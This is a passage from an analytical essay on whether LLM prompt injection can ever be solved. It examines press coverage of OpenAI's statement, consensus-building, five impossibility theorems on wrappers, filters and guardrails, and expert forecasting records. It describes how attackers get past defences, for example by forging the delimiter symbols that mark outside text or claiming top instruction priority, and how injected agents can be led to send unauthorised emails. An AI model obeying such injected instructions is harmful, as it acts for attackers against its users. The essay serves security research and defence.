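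OpenAI published its statement on 22 December. Several outlets kept its hedge, including The Decoder and Fortune. Fortune ran Nolan's *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (2025), whose full headline says such attacks "may never be fully 'solved'". VentureBeat's *OpenAI admits that prompt injection is here to stay* quoted OpenAI accurately but then called the threat "now officially permanent". Knutsson's *OpenAI admits AI browsers face unsolvable prompt attacks* dropped the hedge from its headline. Digi Bangla Tech's *OpenAI Admits Prompt Injection Risks Persist in AI-Powered Browsers* (2025), relying on a TechCrunch story, reported OpenAI as saying that such attacks "can never" be fully solved.

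"Permanent" is not exactly wrong, since OpenAI does expect prompt injection to persist in some form, much as burglary has. But "unlikely" leaves some chance of a full solution, which "permanent" rules out. If that chance were 10 per cent, a research programme aimed at a full solution could be an excellent investment because so many people would benefit, whereas at zero it would be a waste of money. "Permanent" also omits that OpenAI expects to reduce the risk substantially.

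The verb "admits" also makes the claim sound more certain. People admit things that are already true, but OpenAI made a forecast about all future defences, which it could not have known and concealed. Readers of a headline beginning "OpenAI predicts" would have had reason to ask how good the company is at predicting.

### Many headlines from one argument

That winter, a seminar, a government agency and a leading AI company all reached the same conclusion within six weeks, but much of this agreement came from a single argument that had been circulating for three years. CyberScoop wrote that the NCSC's findings aligned with what independent researchers and AI companies had been saying, and VentureBeat called OpenAI's post "validation".

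In September 2022, Willison wrote that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection. In *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, Schneier (2024) traced the problem to the mixing of data and commands. He compared LLMs to old telephone networks, which carried control signals on the same line as callers' voices, so anyone who could imitate the right tone could make free calls. Phone companies fixed this by moving the signals to a separate channel, which Schneier thought impossible for an LLM. In October 2025, he and Raghavan argued against some of the proposed remedies in a passage that Willison (2025) quoted. They argued that attackers can include the special symbols developers use to mark outside text, and can claim the top rank if developers rank instructions by priority. Blue41 and David C made versions of the same argument in the next two months.

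David C linked to Willison's 2022 post, passed on a rule from an online discussion that Willison took part in, and thanked the security researcher Johann Rehberger for talking through the post with him. He presumably checked the argument before adopting it, so his agreement is worth something, but the NCSC did not discover the problem independently. OpenAI added new evidence, because its trained attacker found kinds of attack that its human testers had missed. That evidence concerns OpenAI's defences in 2025 and doesn't show what defences will be like in 20 years.

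News coverage further inflates the apparent number of sources. Fortune, The Decoder, VentureBeat, TechCrunch, Gizmodo, Knutsson, Digi Bangla Tech and TechVerda all covered OpenAI's post. Suppose the post should double the odds that prompt injection will never be fully solved. A reader who treated the eight articles as separate confirmations would double the odds eight times, multiplying them by 256 instead of 2.

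The OECD's database of AI incidents avoids this mistake by grouping stories about the same event. Its entry *OpenAI Admits Ongoing Security Risks from Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic AI* (2025) combines the TechCrunch and Gizmodo stories. However, it classifies them as an incident in which harm had already occurred, and gives unauthorised emails as an example. That probably refers to the resignation letter, which OpenAI's own attacker produced as a demonstration.

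Numbers can lose their qualifications in the same way. VentureBeat asked 100 technical decision-makers whether their organisation had bought and installed dedicated defences against prompt injection. 34.7 per cent said yes, and the other 65.3 per cent said no or could not confirm. Later, the article described this whole second group as organisations "operating without dedicated protections", although some respondents may not have known what their company had bought. TechVerda's *OpenAI Confirms Prompt Injection Is Permanent* (2025) reused the survey a few days later, and its headline described 65 per cent of enterprises as "flying blind".

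Different meetings sometimes include the same experts. In April 2026, the US National Academies, which advise the American government on science, held a two-day meeting on securing AI systems. Its programme, *Securing AI Systems* (2026), lists speakers including Hyrum Anderson and Jonathan Petit, who had both been at Dagstuhl, and Vassilev, who proved the theorem about guardrails. An overlap of two participants is small, but if both meetings reached the same conclusion, they would not be entirely independent evidence for it.

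### Workshops and consensus studies

The National Academies' rules would have kept a sentence like Van hamme's out of an official document. The Academies publish proceedings, which record what people said at a workshop, and consensus studies, which present conclusions that a committee has agreed on. Under their review guidelines, proceedings "do not present the consensus view" of the participants. Reviewers check that each opinion is attributed to a named person, and look for statements that readers might mistake for a consensus.

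A consensus study takes much more work. The National Academies' *Our Study Process*, as it stood in 2016, starts with a written question. Staff then assemble a committee with a balance of perspectives and publish the provisional list of members for comment. A strong opinion doesn't disqualify anyone, but a financial interest that the work could directly affect normally does. The committee gathers evidence mostly in public and deliberates in private. Outside experts review the draft anonymously, the committee has to answer their comments, and the sponsor can't request changes. Members have the right to publish a dissent.

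By these standards, the official Dagstuhl report is close to a set of proceedings, since nearly everything in it has named authors. Van hamme could have spoken at a National Academies workshop, but his stake in Blue41 would probably have kept him off a committee asked whether filters can ever work. The rules cover only what the National Academies publish, so they wouldn't stop an attendee from describing a "clear consensus" on a company website.

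The procedure is also slow, and it can produce a consensus only on the questions that sponsors and staff choose. According to *Securing AI Systems* (D'Amico, 2026), the April meeting was to lead to a paper on research priorities. Such a paper would help researchers decide what to work on, but it wouldn't necessarily settle whether anyone can solve the problem.

### The IPCC and the ice sheets

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, uses fixed terms to show how certain its authors are. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out the system. Authors rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement among experts as low, medium or high. Together these ratings determine a level of confidence, from very low to very high.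 When authors can estimate a probability, they use words with defined ranges, such as "very likely" for at least 90 per cent and "unlikely" for 0 to 33 per cent. If OpenAI had been using this scale, its phrase "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" would have allowed up to a 33 per cent chance of a full solution.

Rating evidence and agreement separately would be especially useful for the Dagstuhl claim. The claim that attackers can get past most of today's defences might be rated "robust evidence, high agreement". The claim that they always will might get only "limited evidence", and nobody could rate the agreement without a vote. However, Future Earth's *Medium confusion* argues that the system's three overlapping scales are confusing, and that readers interpret terms without numbers as very different probabilities.

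Careful wording also can't restore what a consensus leaves out. In its 2007 assessment, the IPCC projected that sea levels would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by 2100. *Climate change the limits of consensus* (Grist) explains that this range came largely from the expansion of warming water, melting glaciers outside the polar regions and gradual changes in the ice sheets. It did not include the possibility that ice would start flowing into the sea much faster. The IPCC mentioned that possibility in its summary, but said there was "no consensus" on how large the effect would be. The previous assessment had included a judgement about the West Antarctic ice sheet, but the 2007 authors thought experts no longer agreed enough to estimate the likelihood of a rapid collapse, according to a history quoted in *On the rapid disintegration of projections* (Curry, 2012).

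Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007) argued in *The Limits of Consensus* that the emphasis on consensus focused policymakers on the expected outcomes, when they also needed to know about the extreme possibilities that "consensus may exclude or downplay". A climate scientist made the same point to IEEE Spectrum in *Climate scientist questions consensus process*, adding that the points of disagreement may be the most important. A published reply, *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008), accused Oppenheimer and colleagues of "several misleading statements", including the suggestion that a premature drive for consensus had led the IPCC to understate the risk. The IPCC had stated the uncertainty openly, but a reader who remembered only the range would have missed it, just as someone who saw only the headlines would have missed David C's comparison with SQL injection.

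The IPCC's procedure probably errs toward caution, and Blue41's post toward overstatement. When many authors have to approve every sentence, they tend to remove whatever some of them doubt. One person summarising a week of conversation doesn't need anyone else's approval, so the summary can end up with the boldest wording.

One remedy is to publish the disagreement along with the conclusion. The philosophers John Beatty and Alfred Moore argued in 2010 that experts should not aim for unanimity. According to *Scientific Consensus-Seeking*, their criticism is that assessments driven by consensus can mask legitimate disagreement. They thought a conclusion gets its authority from the quality of the discussion behind it, and that a minority the majority can't easily dismiss improves that discussion. Experts can agree to let a position stand as their group's while openly reporting that some of them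 still reject it.

Dang (2023) proposes in *Minority Reports* that scientists who don't reach a consensus publish a minority report alongside the majority's. A majority report on its own can hide that people reached the same conclusion for conflicting reasons. At Dagstuhl, one participant might have thought LLMs insecure because they cannot separate instructions from data, and another because no finite set of rules can cover every attack. A new kind of model might fix the first problem but not the second, so readers would need to know how many participants held each view.

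## What the impossibility theorems prove

If someone had proved that language models can never be secure, the number of people at Dagstuhl who agreed would hardly matter, because anyone with the right training could check the proof. But a theorem covers only the cases that meet its assumptions, so a proof that one kind of defence must fail is no evidence against a different kind.

Researchers have published several impossibility theorems about AI. Participants at Dagstuhl could have known about two of the five discussed here, which appeared in 2024 and July 2025. The other three appeared in 2026, too late to influence the consensus, although they could still show that it was right.

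### The defence trilemma

*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) studies wrappers, which are programs that rewrite a prompt before the model sees it. A wrapper *D* turns each prompt *x* into *D(x)*. The paper assumes every prompt *x* has a score *f(x)* for how badly the model behaves in response. A prompt is safe if its score is below some threshold τ, unsafe if above τ, and on the boundary if equal to τ.

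A developer might want the wrapper to be continuous, meaning that a small change to a prompt makes only a small change to the rewritten version. The developer might also want it to preserve utility, meaning that it leaves every safe prompt unchanged, and to be complete, meaning that every rewritten prompt scores below τ. Bhatt and colleagues proved that no wrapper can have all three properties if the score is also continuous, at least one prompt is safe and one unsafe, and the space of prompts is connected (all in one piece, like a line with no gaps).

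Suppose the prompts are the points on a line from 0 to 1, each prompt's score is its position, and the threshold is 0.5. The wrapper has to leave 0.4, 0.49 and 0.4999 unchanged because they are safe. It can't suddenly jump, so it must also leave 0.5 unchanged, and 0.5 is not below the threshold. The general proof has five steps:

1. If a series of unchanged prompts gets closer and closer to some limit, the wrapper leaves the limit unchanged too, because it is continuous. Mathematicians call a set that contains all its limits closed, so the unchanged prompts form a closed set.
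2. Every safe prompt is unchanged. By step 1, so is every prompt that is a limit of safe prompts.
3. The safe prompts form an open set: since the score is continuous, any prompt that scores below τ has a neighbourhood of prompts that do too. In a connected space, the only sets that are both open and closed are the empty set and the whole space. The safe set is neither, so it isn't closed. Some prompt *z* is therefore a limit of safe prompts without being safe itself.
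4. The score of *z* can't be above τ, because it is a limit of scores below τ. It can't be below τ either, because *z* isn't safe. So *f(z)* = τ.
5. By step 2, *D(z)* = *z*. The wrapper passes *z* through unrepaired, with a score of exactly τ, so it isn't complete.

Step 1 also assumes that any two different prompts have neighbourhoods that don't overlap. Bhatt and colleagues checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematics, so the remaining question is whether real prompts and wrappers meet the assumptions.

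Even where they do, the failure may be tiny. On the line from 0 to 1, a wrapper could leave everything below 0.5 alone and replace any higher *x* with 1 − *x*, folding the line in half. It would turn 0.9 into 0.1 and 0.6 into 0.4. This wrapper is continuous, and the only prompt it fails to make safe is 0.5. If real harm starts at 0.5, the developer could fold the line at 0.4 instead, and no rewritten prompt would score above 0.4. But the wrapper would then also rewrite some harmless prompts between 0.4 and 0.5. Bhatt and colleagues similarly recommend setting the threshold so that the model's behaviour at the boundary is harmless, such as a polite refusal.

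### From one prompt to a whole region

Bhatt and colleagues also proved stronger theorems by assuming limits on how fast the score and the wrapper's output can change. Suppose that moving a prompt by a distance *d* changes its score by at most *L* × *d*, and that the wrapper can increase the distance between two prompts by at most a factor of *K*. Then a prompt at distance *d* from *z* still scores at least τ − *LKd* after rewriting. Prompts near *z* may therefore end up below the threshold, but not far below it.

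The wrapper can lower the score of a prompt at distance *d* from *z* by at most ℓ(*K* + 1)*d*, where ℓ is the most that the score changes per unit of distance when the wrapper moves a prompt. If the score rises faster than this limit in some direction from *z*, a whole region of prompts stays strictly unsafe.

For Llama-3-8B with an imagined wrapper, Bhatt and colleagues estimate that the score rises by about 5 per unit of distance and that ℓ and *K* are both about 1. If the score keeps rising at that rate, it will be 0.5 above the threshold at a distance of 0.1. The wrapper can lower it by at most 0.2 there, so the score stays at least 0.3 above the threshold.

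This requires the wrapper to move prompts in directions where the score changes slowly. If the score can change equally fast in the direction the wrapper uses, the theorem doesn't identify any unsafe region. In the folded line, for example, the score rises by 1 per unit of distance and the wrapper can lower it by up to 2.

Adding more turns of conversation or randomness doesn't necessarily help either. The basic theorem applies again at each turn, and a version of it holds for wrappers that rewrite prompts at random, as long as the average score after rewriting changes continuously.

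### Real prompts have gaps between them

The assumption of a connected space fits text poorly. A prompt is a string of tokens, and there is nothing halfway between "cat" and "dog". Bhatt and colleagues reply, correctly, that any finite set of measured scores can be extended to a continuous score on a connected space, where their theorem holds. But the boundary prompt might then be a point between two strings, which nobody could type. A wrapper that works on actual strings also doesn't need to be continuous.

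Another theorem covers finite sets of prompts and does not assume continuity. If a wrapper leaves safe prompts alone and makes every other prompt safe, it must turn two different prompts into the same one. If *u* is an unsafe prompt, its rewritten version *D(u)* is safe, so the wrapper would leave *D(u)* unchanged if someone typed it. Both *u* and *D(u)* therefore come out as *D(u)*. This is a very minor limitation, since few users would object to a wrapper that replaced every unsafe prompt with "politely decline".

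The trilemma assumes continuity, so it doesn't apply to a filter that blocks prompts, because a refusal is a discontinuous jump. Bhatt and colleagues list other exceptions, including safety training, changes to the model's architecture, output filters and human review.

Their own experiment shows how much difference a jump can make. They scored GPT-3.5 Turbo's behaviour on 82 kinds of prompt arranged on a grid, 66 of which were unsafe, then simulated wrappers that could jump to another square. The number of unsafe kinds fell to 55 with a reach of one square, 29 with a reach of three, 3 with a reach of five and 0 with a reach of eight. But these wrappers used the measured scores, while a real one would have to guess which prompts were dangerous. Guessing this is the hard part of defending a model, but the trilemma doesn't depend on that difficulty, since its proof would apply even to a wrapper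 that knew every score.

In another test, the theorem correctly predicted that three kinds of prompt would stay unsafe under a continuous wrapper. But Bhatt and colleagues designed that wrapper to move prompts almost at right angles to the direction of safety, so it was unlikely to help much.

### Instructions and data in one stream

The usual explanation of prompt injection is that instructions and outside text reach the model as one sequence. In *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) tried to turn this explanation into a theorem. They conclude that perfect prevention is impossible inside any model that works this way.

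Their argument starts with how well anyone could tell, from a single internal representation, whether a piece of text came from a trusted source. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, even the best possible method makes errors at a rate of

½ × (1 − TV),

where TV is the total variation distance between the two kinds of representation. It is 0 if they are distributed identically and 1 if they never overlap. A distance of 0.9 would mean an error rate of 5 per cent. Representations of single tokens certainly overlap, since the word "the" enters the model in the same form whoever wrote it. Deeper in the model, where context has altered the representations, Pant and colleagues assume some overlap. Their measurements in one small model fit this assumption but don't prove it.

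The next step is that untrusted text affects the model's decisions, as it must for the model to summarise an email. Finally, there are unlimited ways to write the same message, and developers can train the model on only a finite number of them. Good behaviour on those can't guarantee good behaviour on the rest.

This much is sound, but the last step of the main proof goes from "the model is not guaranteed to behave correctly on some new wording" to "the model fails on it". A pupil who gets a hundred sums right isn't guaranteed to get the next one right, but she may never get one wrong. The proof supports the weaker conclusion that training on examples can't by itself guarantee that the model will behave correctly.

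The theorem's central property, which Pant and colleagues call semantic-faithful control, also isn't quite the same as immunity to prompt injection. It requires that decisions such as whether to refuse or use a tool depend on the untrusted text's meaning and not its wording. A model that obeyed every stranger's instruction, however worded, would satisfy this requirement and be completely insecure. A model that refused every request would satisfy it too, so the property isn't strictly impossible in the present design.

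Pant and colleagues tried five prompt injections on two small models, and both models refused all five. The injections changed the length and tone of some replies, which shows that untrusted text influences the output. The researchers acknowledge that this influence is not a direct violation of their property.

They exempt systems that separate instructions from data by design. A developer could process the two in separate components, attach a source label that no user can forge, or leave decisions about tools to a program outside the model. They mention ASIDE, a 2025 design that gives instruction and data tokens different representations from the first layer onwards, as an early example of the separation they want. Their claim, like Schneier and Raghavan's, is about the present design.

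### Filters that are faster than the model

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) used cryptography to study filters that check prompts before a model sees them. They proved that for some LLMs, no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell certain harmful prompts from innocent ones. Unlike the trilemma, this result covers filters that refuse prompts.

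The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These puzzles take very little time to create, but nobody can solve them without a set amount of computation, however many computers they use. Cryptographers widely believe that such puzzles exist, but nobody has proved it.

The limit on the filter's speed is also an assumption. Ball and colleagues defend it by pointing out that a developer with a filter as powerful as the model could use the filter in place of the model, and would also have to make sure the filter was safe. That is a good argument against relying on such a filter, but it doesn't make one impossible. A bank, for example, could decide that checking payment instructions is worth doubling its computing bill.

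The theorem proves only that "there are LLMs" with this weakness. Ball and colleagues built a special model for the proof, and they say that its behaviour may be contrived. They don't show that the models people actually use have the same weakness. They reply that security flaws that once looked contrived have later cost people a lot of money. In 2016 an attacker stole over $60 million from a program on the Ethereum blockchain by using a flaw that experts had treated as a theoretical curiosity.

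They proved a similar result for filters that check a model's output, even if the filter has more computing time than the model. In that proof, they constructed the standard of harm as well as the model, so that no efficient filter can tell harmful outputs from harmless ones. They note that a filter is easy to build for outputs whose harm is easy to recognise.

Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) came out two days after David C's warning about prompt injection. The result it reports is about fast filters and specially built models, but the headline extends it to all protections, permanently. Ball and colleagues conclude that developers can't make a model safe from the outside and should build judgement into it, which suggests they think some protection could work.

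### The theorem behind the talk at Dagstuhl

Wong based the theoretical part of his Dagstuhl talk on *Logicbreaks* (Xue, Khare and colleagues, 2024), a paper he co-wrote. It treats following instructions as a problem in simple logic, with rules of the form "if P and Q, then R". In an example from the video game Minecraft, if you have a sheep, you can make wool, and if you have wool, you can make string. A model follows the rules if it keeps every fact it has, applies every rule whose conditions are met, and adds only facts that the rules support.

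Xue and colleagues proved that a very small, single-layer transformer (the type of network used in today's LLMs) can follow such rules perfectly up to a certain length of input. They also proved that an attacker can always make this same model break the rules by adding something to the input. The attacker in the proof can feed numbers directly into the model, including negative numbers that don't occur in its normal input, while a chatbot user can only send text.

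Xue and colleagues also tested small transformers that had learned the rules from data. Two of the three theoretical attacks worked on these models. In larger LLMs, successful attacks produced attention patterns similar to those the theory predicts, but they call this link "only correlational" and warn against drawing definitive conclusions about large models from it. They studied only rules written in the prompt and excluded those a model learns in safety training, which are the rules most jailbreaks are meant to break.

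The summary of Wong's talk in Günnemann and colleagues' report includes none of these limits, and its phrase "architectural inevitability" is stronger than the paper supports. The summary doesn't record whether the audience questioned him about this. Wong's second impossibility result was empirical, so it wasn't a theorem. He also cited a 2025 paper he co-wrote on boosting LLMs' attention to make them follow instructions better, so he presumably thought developers could improve the mechanism he was criticising.

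### Rules that no program can check

A perfect filter on a model's output blocks everything a rule forbids and lets everything else through. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) proved that if the model can produce any string of text, such a filter exists exactly when some program can always decide whether a given text breaks the rule.

A filter can block every forbidden text and nothing else if the rule is a list of banned phrases, but not if the rule is "never output a program that would delete the user's files". For any program P, one can write a second program that runs P and then deletes the files. A filter that always judged the second program correctly would reveal whether P ever finishes, which Turing proved that no program can work out in every case. For rules like this, any filter that blocks everything forbidden must also block infinitely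 many harmless texts.

Of the five theorems, this one comes closest to "impossible in principle", because it holds however the filter is built, even if the filter is another language model. But it rules out only perfect filters, and Amer and colleagues explain what else it leaves open. Real models have a maximum output length, which makes the number of possible outputs finite, so a perfect filter exists in theory even if nobody knows how to build it. A monitor that watches a program run can also perfectly enforce a fixed list of forbidden actions, if it sees every action before it happens and can stop any on the list. A filter on the program's text can't do this, because it has to predict what the program will do.

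| Theorem | Main assumptions | Conclusion | Sense of "unfixable" | What escapes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhatt and colleagues | Connected space of prompts; continuous wrapper that leaves safe prompts unchanged | At least one boundary prompt passes through unrepaired; under further conditions, a whole region stays unsafe | Never complete, for one kind of wrapper | Refusing prompts; safety training; new architectures; output filters; limits on an agent's actions |
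| Pant and colleagues | Instructions and data share one pipeline; training covers finitely many wordings | Training can't guarantee that decisions ignore how a text is worded | They claim "impossible in the present design"; the proof shows only that training gives no guarantee | Separate components; source labels that nobody can forge; a program outside the model that controls its tools |
| Ball and colleagues | Time-lock puzzles exist; filter much faster than the model; specially built model | The filter can't tell some harmful prompts from innocent ones | Impossible in principle, for fast filters on some models | Filters as powerful as the model; judgement built into the model; limits on an agent's actions |
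| Xue and colleagues | One-layer model; simple if-then rules in the prompt; attacker can feed in numbers directly | Some input always makes the model break its rules | Impossible in the present design, for a small constructed model | Rules learned in safety training; rules that a separate program enforces |
| Amer and colleagues | Model can produce any text; no program can always decide whether a text breaks the rule | No filter is perfect | Impossible in principle, for perfect filtering under some rules | Rules that a program can check; limited output length; tolerating some errors; monitoring actions |

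None of the five theorems proves that every system containing an LLM is insecure. Together they don't prove it either, because a developer can use several of the exceptions at once, for example by refusing suspicious prompts and limiting what the model may do.

### Whether an attacker can find the failure

Most of these theorems prove only that a failure exists. A safe with a 20-digit combination also has a failure in this sense, since one of the combinations opens it. But a thief who could try a billion combinations a second would need about 1,600 years on average to find it, so proving that the combination exists doesn't show that the safe is broken.

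A theorem would support the Dagstuhl sentence about "determined adversaries" only if it showed that the attacker can find a failure with resources someone would be willing to commit, and that the failure does real harm.

Amer and colleagues give a simple formula for this. Let α be the chance that a given use of the system comes from an attacker, σ the chance that the attacker gets a forbidden output past the filter, and λ the smallest loss that such an output causes. The expected loss per use is then at least

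α × σ × λ.

Suppose that one use in a hundred comes from an attacker and that each successful attack costs $10,000. If attackers succeed half the time, the expected loss is at least $50 per use, and hardly any business could afford to run the system. If they succeed once in a million attempts, that minimum falls to a hundredth of a cent per use. The filter is imperfect in both cases, and the theorem doesn't help a developer find out which case applies.

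A low average error rate doesn't settle the question either. Amer and colleagues show that, for any rule, some filter blocks everything forbidden and wrongly blocks harmless outputs as rarely as you like in ordinary use, although no general procedure can build such a filter for every rule. But if a filter lets some forbidden outputs through, attackers will look for those outputs, however rarely ordinary users encounter them.

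Ball and colleagues' theorem does account for the attacker's effort, since an attacker can produce the harmful prompts about as quickly as an innocent user writes ordinary ones. Of the five theorems, it best supports the phrase "determined adversaries", but the proof works only for their specially built model.

Bhatt and colleagues also compare how much work the attacker and defender must do. If each step improves an attack's score by at least 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, the attacker needs at most 100 steps. A defender who checks every cell of a grid with 25 divisions on each side has 625 to check in two dimensions and nearly 100 trillion in ten. The comparison assumes that the attacker always makes progress and that the defender learns nothing about one cell from checking another. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that a defence that generalises could avoid checking so many cells.

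That leaves testing. Finding a jailbreak proves that one exists, as *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (2025) points out, but a failed search doesn't prove that there is none. A defence could hold for years without refuting the claim that it will eventually fail. Tests can measure how much effort an attack takes, which is usually what a company needs to know.

An attacker who fools the model may still be unable to do harm. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) studies agents that fix their plan before reading any untrusted text. It proves that if reading untrusted text immediately removes such an agent's access to every tool an injection could use, an injection can't leak anything the plan wouldn't have revealed anyway. The theorem covers a model that obeys everything it reads, provided that each injected instruction triggers only one tool call and that the model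 doesn't use secret data to decide when to obey. Losing tools makes the agent less useful, because it can't reply to an email it has read if it can no longer send. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) extends the result from leaks to actions the user never asked for.

### How three older theorems turned out

Computer scientists have lived with impossibility theorems for decades. In 1984 Fred Cohen proved that no program can correctly decide, for every other program, whether it is a virus. He imagined a program that runs a supposedly perfect detector on itself and spreads only if the detector calls it harmless. The detector is wrong either way, because the program spreads if it is called harmless and never spreads if it is called a virus.

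The theorem is still true, but people stopped needing a perfect detector. Antivirus programs look for known viruses and suspicious behaviour, and they accept some misses and false alarms. Phone makers went further. By default, an iPhone runs only apps that Apple has approved and confines each app to its own area, so security doesn't depend on judging every program anyone might write. Malware still does plenty of damage, so protection against computer viruses is "never complete" in the sense used for prompt injection, but billions of people bank on their phones anyway.

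Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson presented a theorem in 1983, and published it in a journal in 1985, about computers that have to agree on something, such as whether a payment went through. They proved that if messages can take any length of time to arrive and even one computer might crash, no fixed procedure can guarantee that the others will reach agreement. The others can't tell a crashed computer from a slow one, so they may wait forever for one that has crashed or contradict one that is only slow.

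Engineers got round this by giving up part of the guarantee. Later in 1983, Michael Ben-Or showed that computers can reach agreement with probability 1 if they sometimes make random choices. Paxos, which Leslie Lamport published in 1998, never allows two computers to settle on different answers, though in theory it could run for ever without settling on any. In practice, messages usually arrive quickly enough for the computers to agree within a fraction of a second, and large online services depend on such methods.

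The third theorem concerns obfuscation, or scrambling a program so that it still works but nobody can understand how. In 2001 Boaz Barak and six colleagues studied the strongest version, in which the scrambled program reveals nothing that people couldn't learn by running it. They proved that no method can do this for every program. Like Ball and colleagues, they proved it by constructing special programs for which this kind of obfuscation fails.

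They also suggested a weaker goal, called indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs of the same size do exactly the same thing, nobody should be able to tell which of them a scrambled version came from. For years it was unclear whether this was achievable or useful. In 2013 a group of cryptographers proposed the first plausible method, and in 2020 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed how to achieve it under assumptions that cryptographers already considered reasonable. Sahai co-wrote all three papers, including the one with the impossibility theorem. The early methods were far too slow for ordinary software, but indistinguishability obfuscation turned out to be surprisingly useful. Cryptographers have used it to build time-lock puzzles, for example, as Ball and colleagues mention.

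These three examples all end fairly well, but it would be easy to choose others that don't. Claude Shannon proved in 1948 that there is a limit to how much information a noisy channel can carry reliably. Engineers have since come very close to the limit, but nobody has exceeded it, because they can't choose to have a channel without noise. Developers can, however, avoid most of the conditions that the theorems about LLMs assume. They don't have to use a wrapper that never refuses, rely on a filter much faster than the model, or let an agent keep all its tools while it reads a stranger's email.

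## How often experts are right that something cannot be done

The theorems leave most of the question open, so the claim that language models will always be vulnerable is largely a forecast. Nobody can ever score it as correct, because a fix could still come later. Years without a fix are weak evidence for it. If researchers had a 5 per cent chance of finding a fix each year, the probability of ten years without one would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. If no fix will ever be found, that probability is 100 per cent, so a decade without a fix favours the forecast over this alternative by a factor of only about 1.7.

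It is faster to add dates. Anyone who believes "never" should also give a probability near zero for 2028, 2031 and 2036, and a referee can score those answers as each date passes. The usual measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome,

(p − o)²,

where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. (Cooke's calibration score does a similar job for estimates of quantities.)

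Suppose one expert gives a 2 per cent chance that an AI assistant will have survived a public hacking contest by 2030, and another gives 10 per cent. If no assistant has, their Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.0004 and 0.01. If one has, they are 0.96 and 0.81. If each expert gives the same answer to 20 such questions and two of the events happen, the first averages 0.096 and the second 0.090. The second expert's forecast matched the actual frequency and the first's was five times too low, but their scores barely differ, so it takes many questions to tell a good judge of unlikely events from an overconfident one.

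### Track records

From the 1980s to 2003, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected more than 80,000 forecasts from 284 people who made their living commenting or advising on politics and economics. He published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Events that these experts called impossible or nearly so happened about 15 per cent of the time. Most of the experts also forecast less accurately than simple rules would have, such as assuming that current trends would continue.

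*Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011) tested whether the most respected experts give more accurate answers, using six workshops with 123 specialists in fields such as medicine, animal health and ecology. After briefly describing their careers, participants privately rated how well they and each of their colleagues would do on a set of factual questions. They largely agreed about who would do best, with correlations of 0.68 to 0.94 between people's ratings of themselves and their colleagues' ratings of them.

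These ratings were poor predictors of accuracy. After discussion, the better-regarded people were more accurate in five of the six workshops, but the relationship was weak and never statistically significant. On average, status accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation in accuracy. Each workshop had only 13 to 25 participants, so the analysis could have missed a moderate effect. Still, the group's average answer was usually at least as accurate as its most respected member's.

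One result from computer security partly favours the Dagstuhl group. Holm, Sommestad and colleagues (2014), in *Indicators of expert judgement and their significance*, looked for ways to identify well-calibrated experts without testing them directly. They found that agreement with other experts was a moderately good indicator, while experience and self-reported knowledge didn't help. So a security specialist who disagrees with all the others is probably less well calibrated than they are. But the study compared individuals within a group, on questions with known answers, so its result can't be used to identify a question on which the whole group is wrong.

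### Forecasts of AI progress

In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 domain experts and superforecasters to predict risks and technological progress. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to what AI systems went on to achieve:

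| What happened | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

A forecaster who gave the Olympiad result a 2.3 per cent chance has a Brier score of 0.95 on that question, close to the worst possible. These four misses shouldn't be counted as independent, though, because rapid progress in language models caused them all.

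The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to remove 60 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually removed. Correcting for expert pessimism by assuming faster progress in every field would have made the climate forecasts worse.

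Over all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a rule that assumed nothing would change, partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. The median forecast was much more accurate than individual ones. Accuracy on these short-range questions was almost uncorrelated with people's beliefs about risks by 2100, so even a long record of good short-term forecasts might not show whom to trust when the claim is that something can never be done.

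### Machine translation after 1966

The most notorious expert verdict against a branch of AI came from the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), which the US National Academy of Sciences set up in 1964. The Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation were funding research on machine translation, mainly from Russian, and wanted advice. Two members of the tiny committee had once worked on machine translation and, according to Hutchins's *ALPAC* (1996), had become disillusioned. The committee heard evidence from researchers still in the field, and its chairman, John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories, reported that all its members had reached the same conclusions.

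ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) presented strong evidence about the state of machine translation. It reproduced four systems' translations of a Russian article on space biology, in one of which the guinea pigs became "maritime piglets". People who read unedited machine translations of physics papers were 21 per cent slower and understood 29 per cent less than people who read human translations. Editing made the output usable, but edited machine translation cost the Air Force $36 per thousand words, while a human translator on contract cost $33. There were also more translators looking for work than the government needed.

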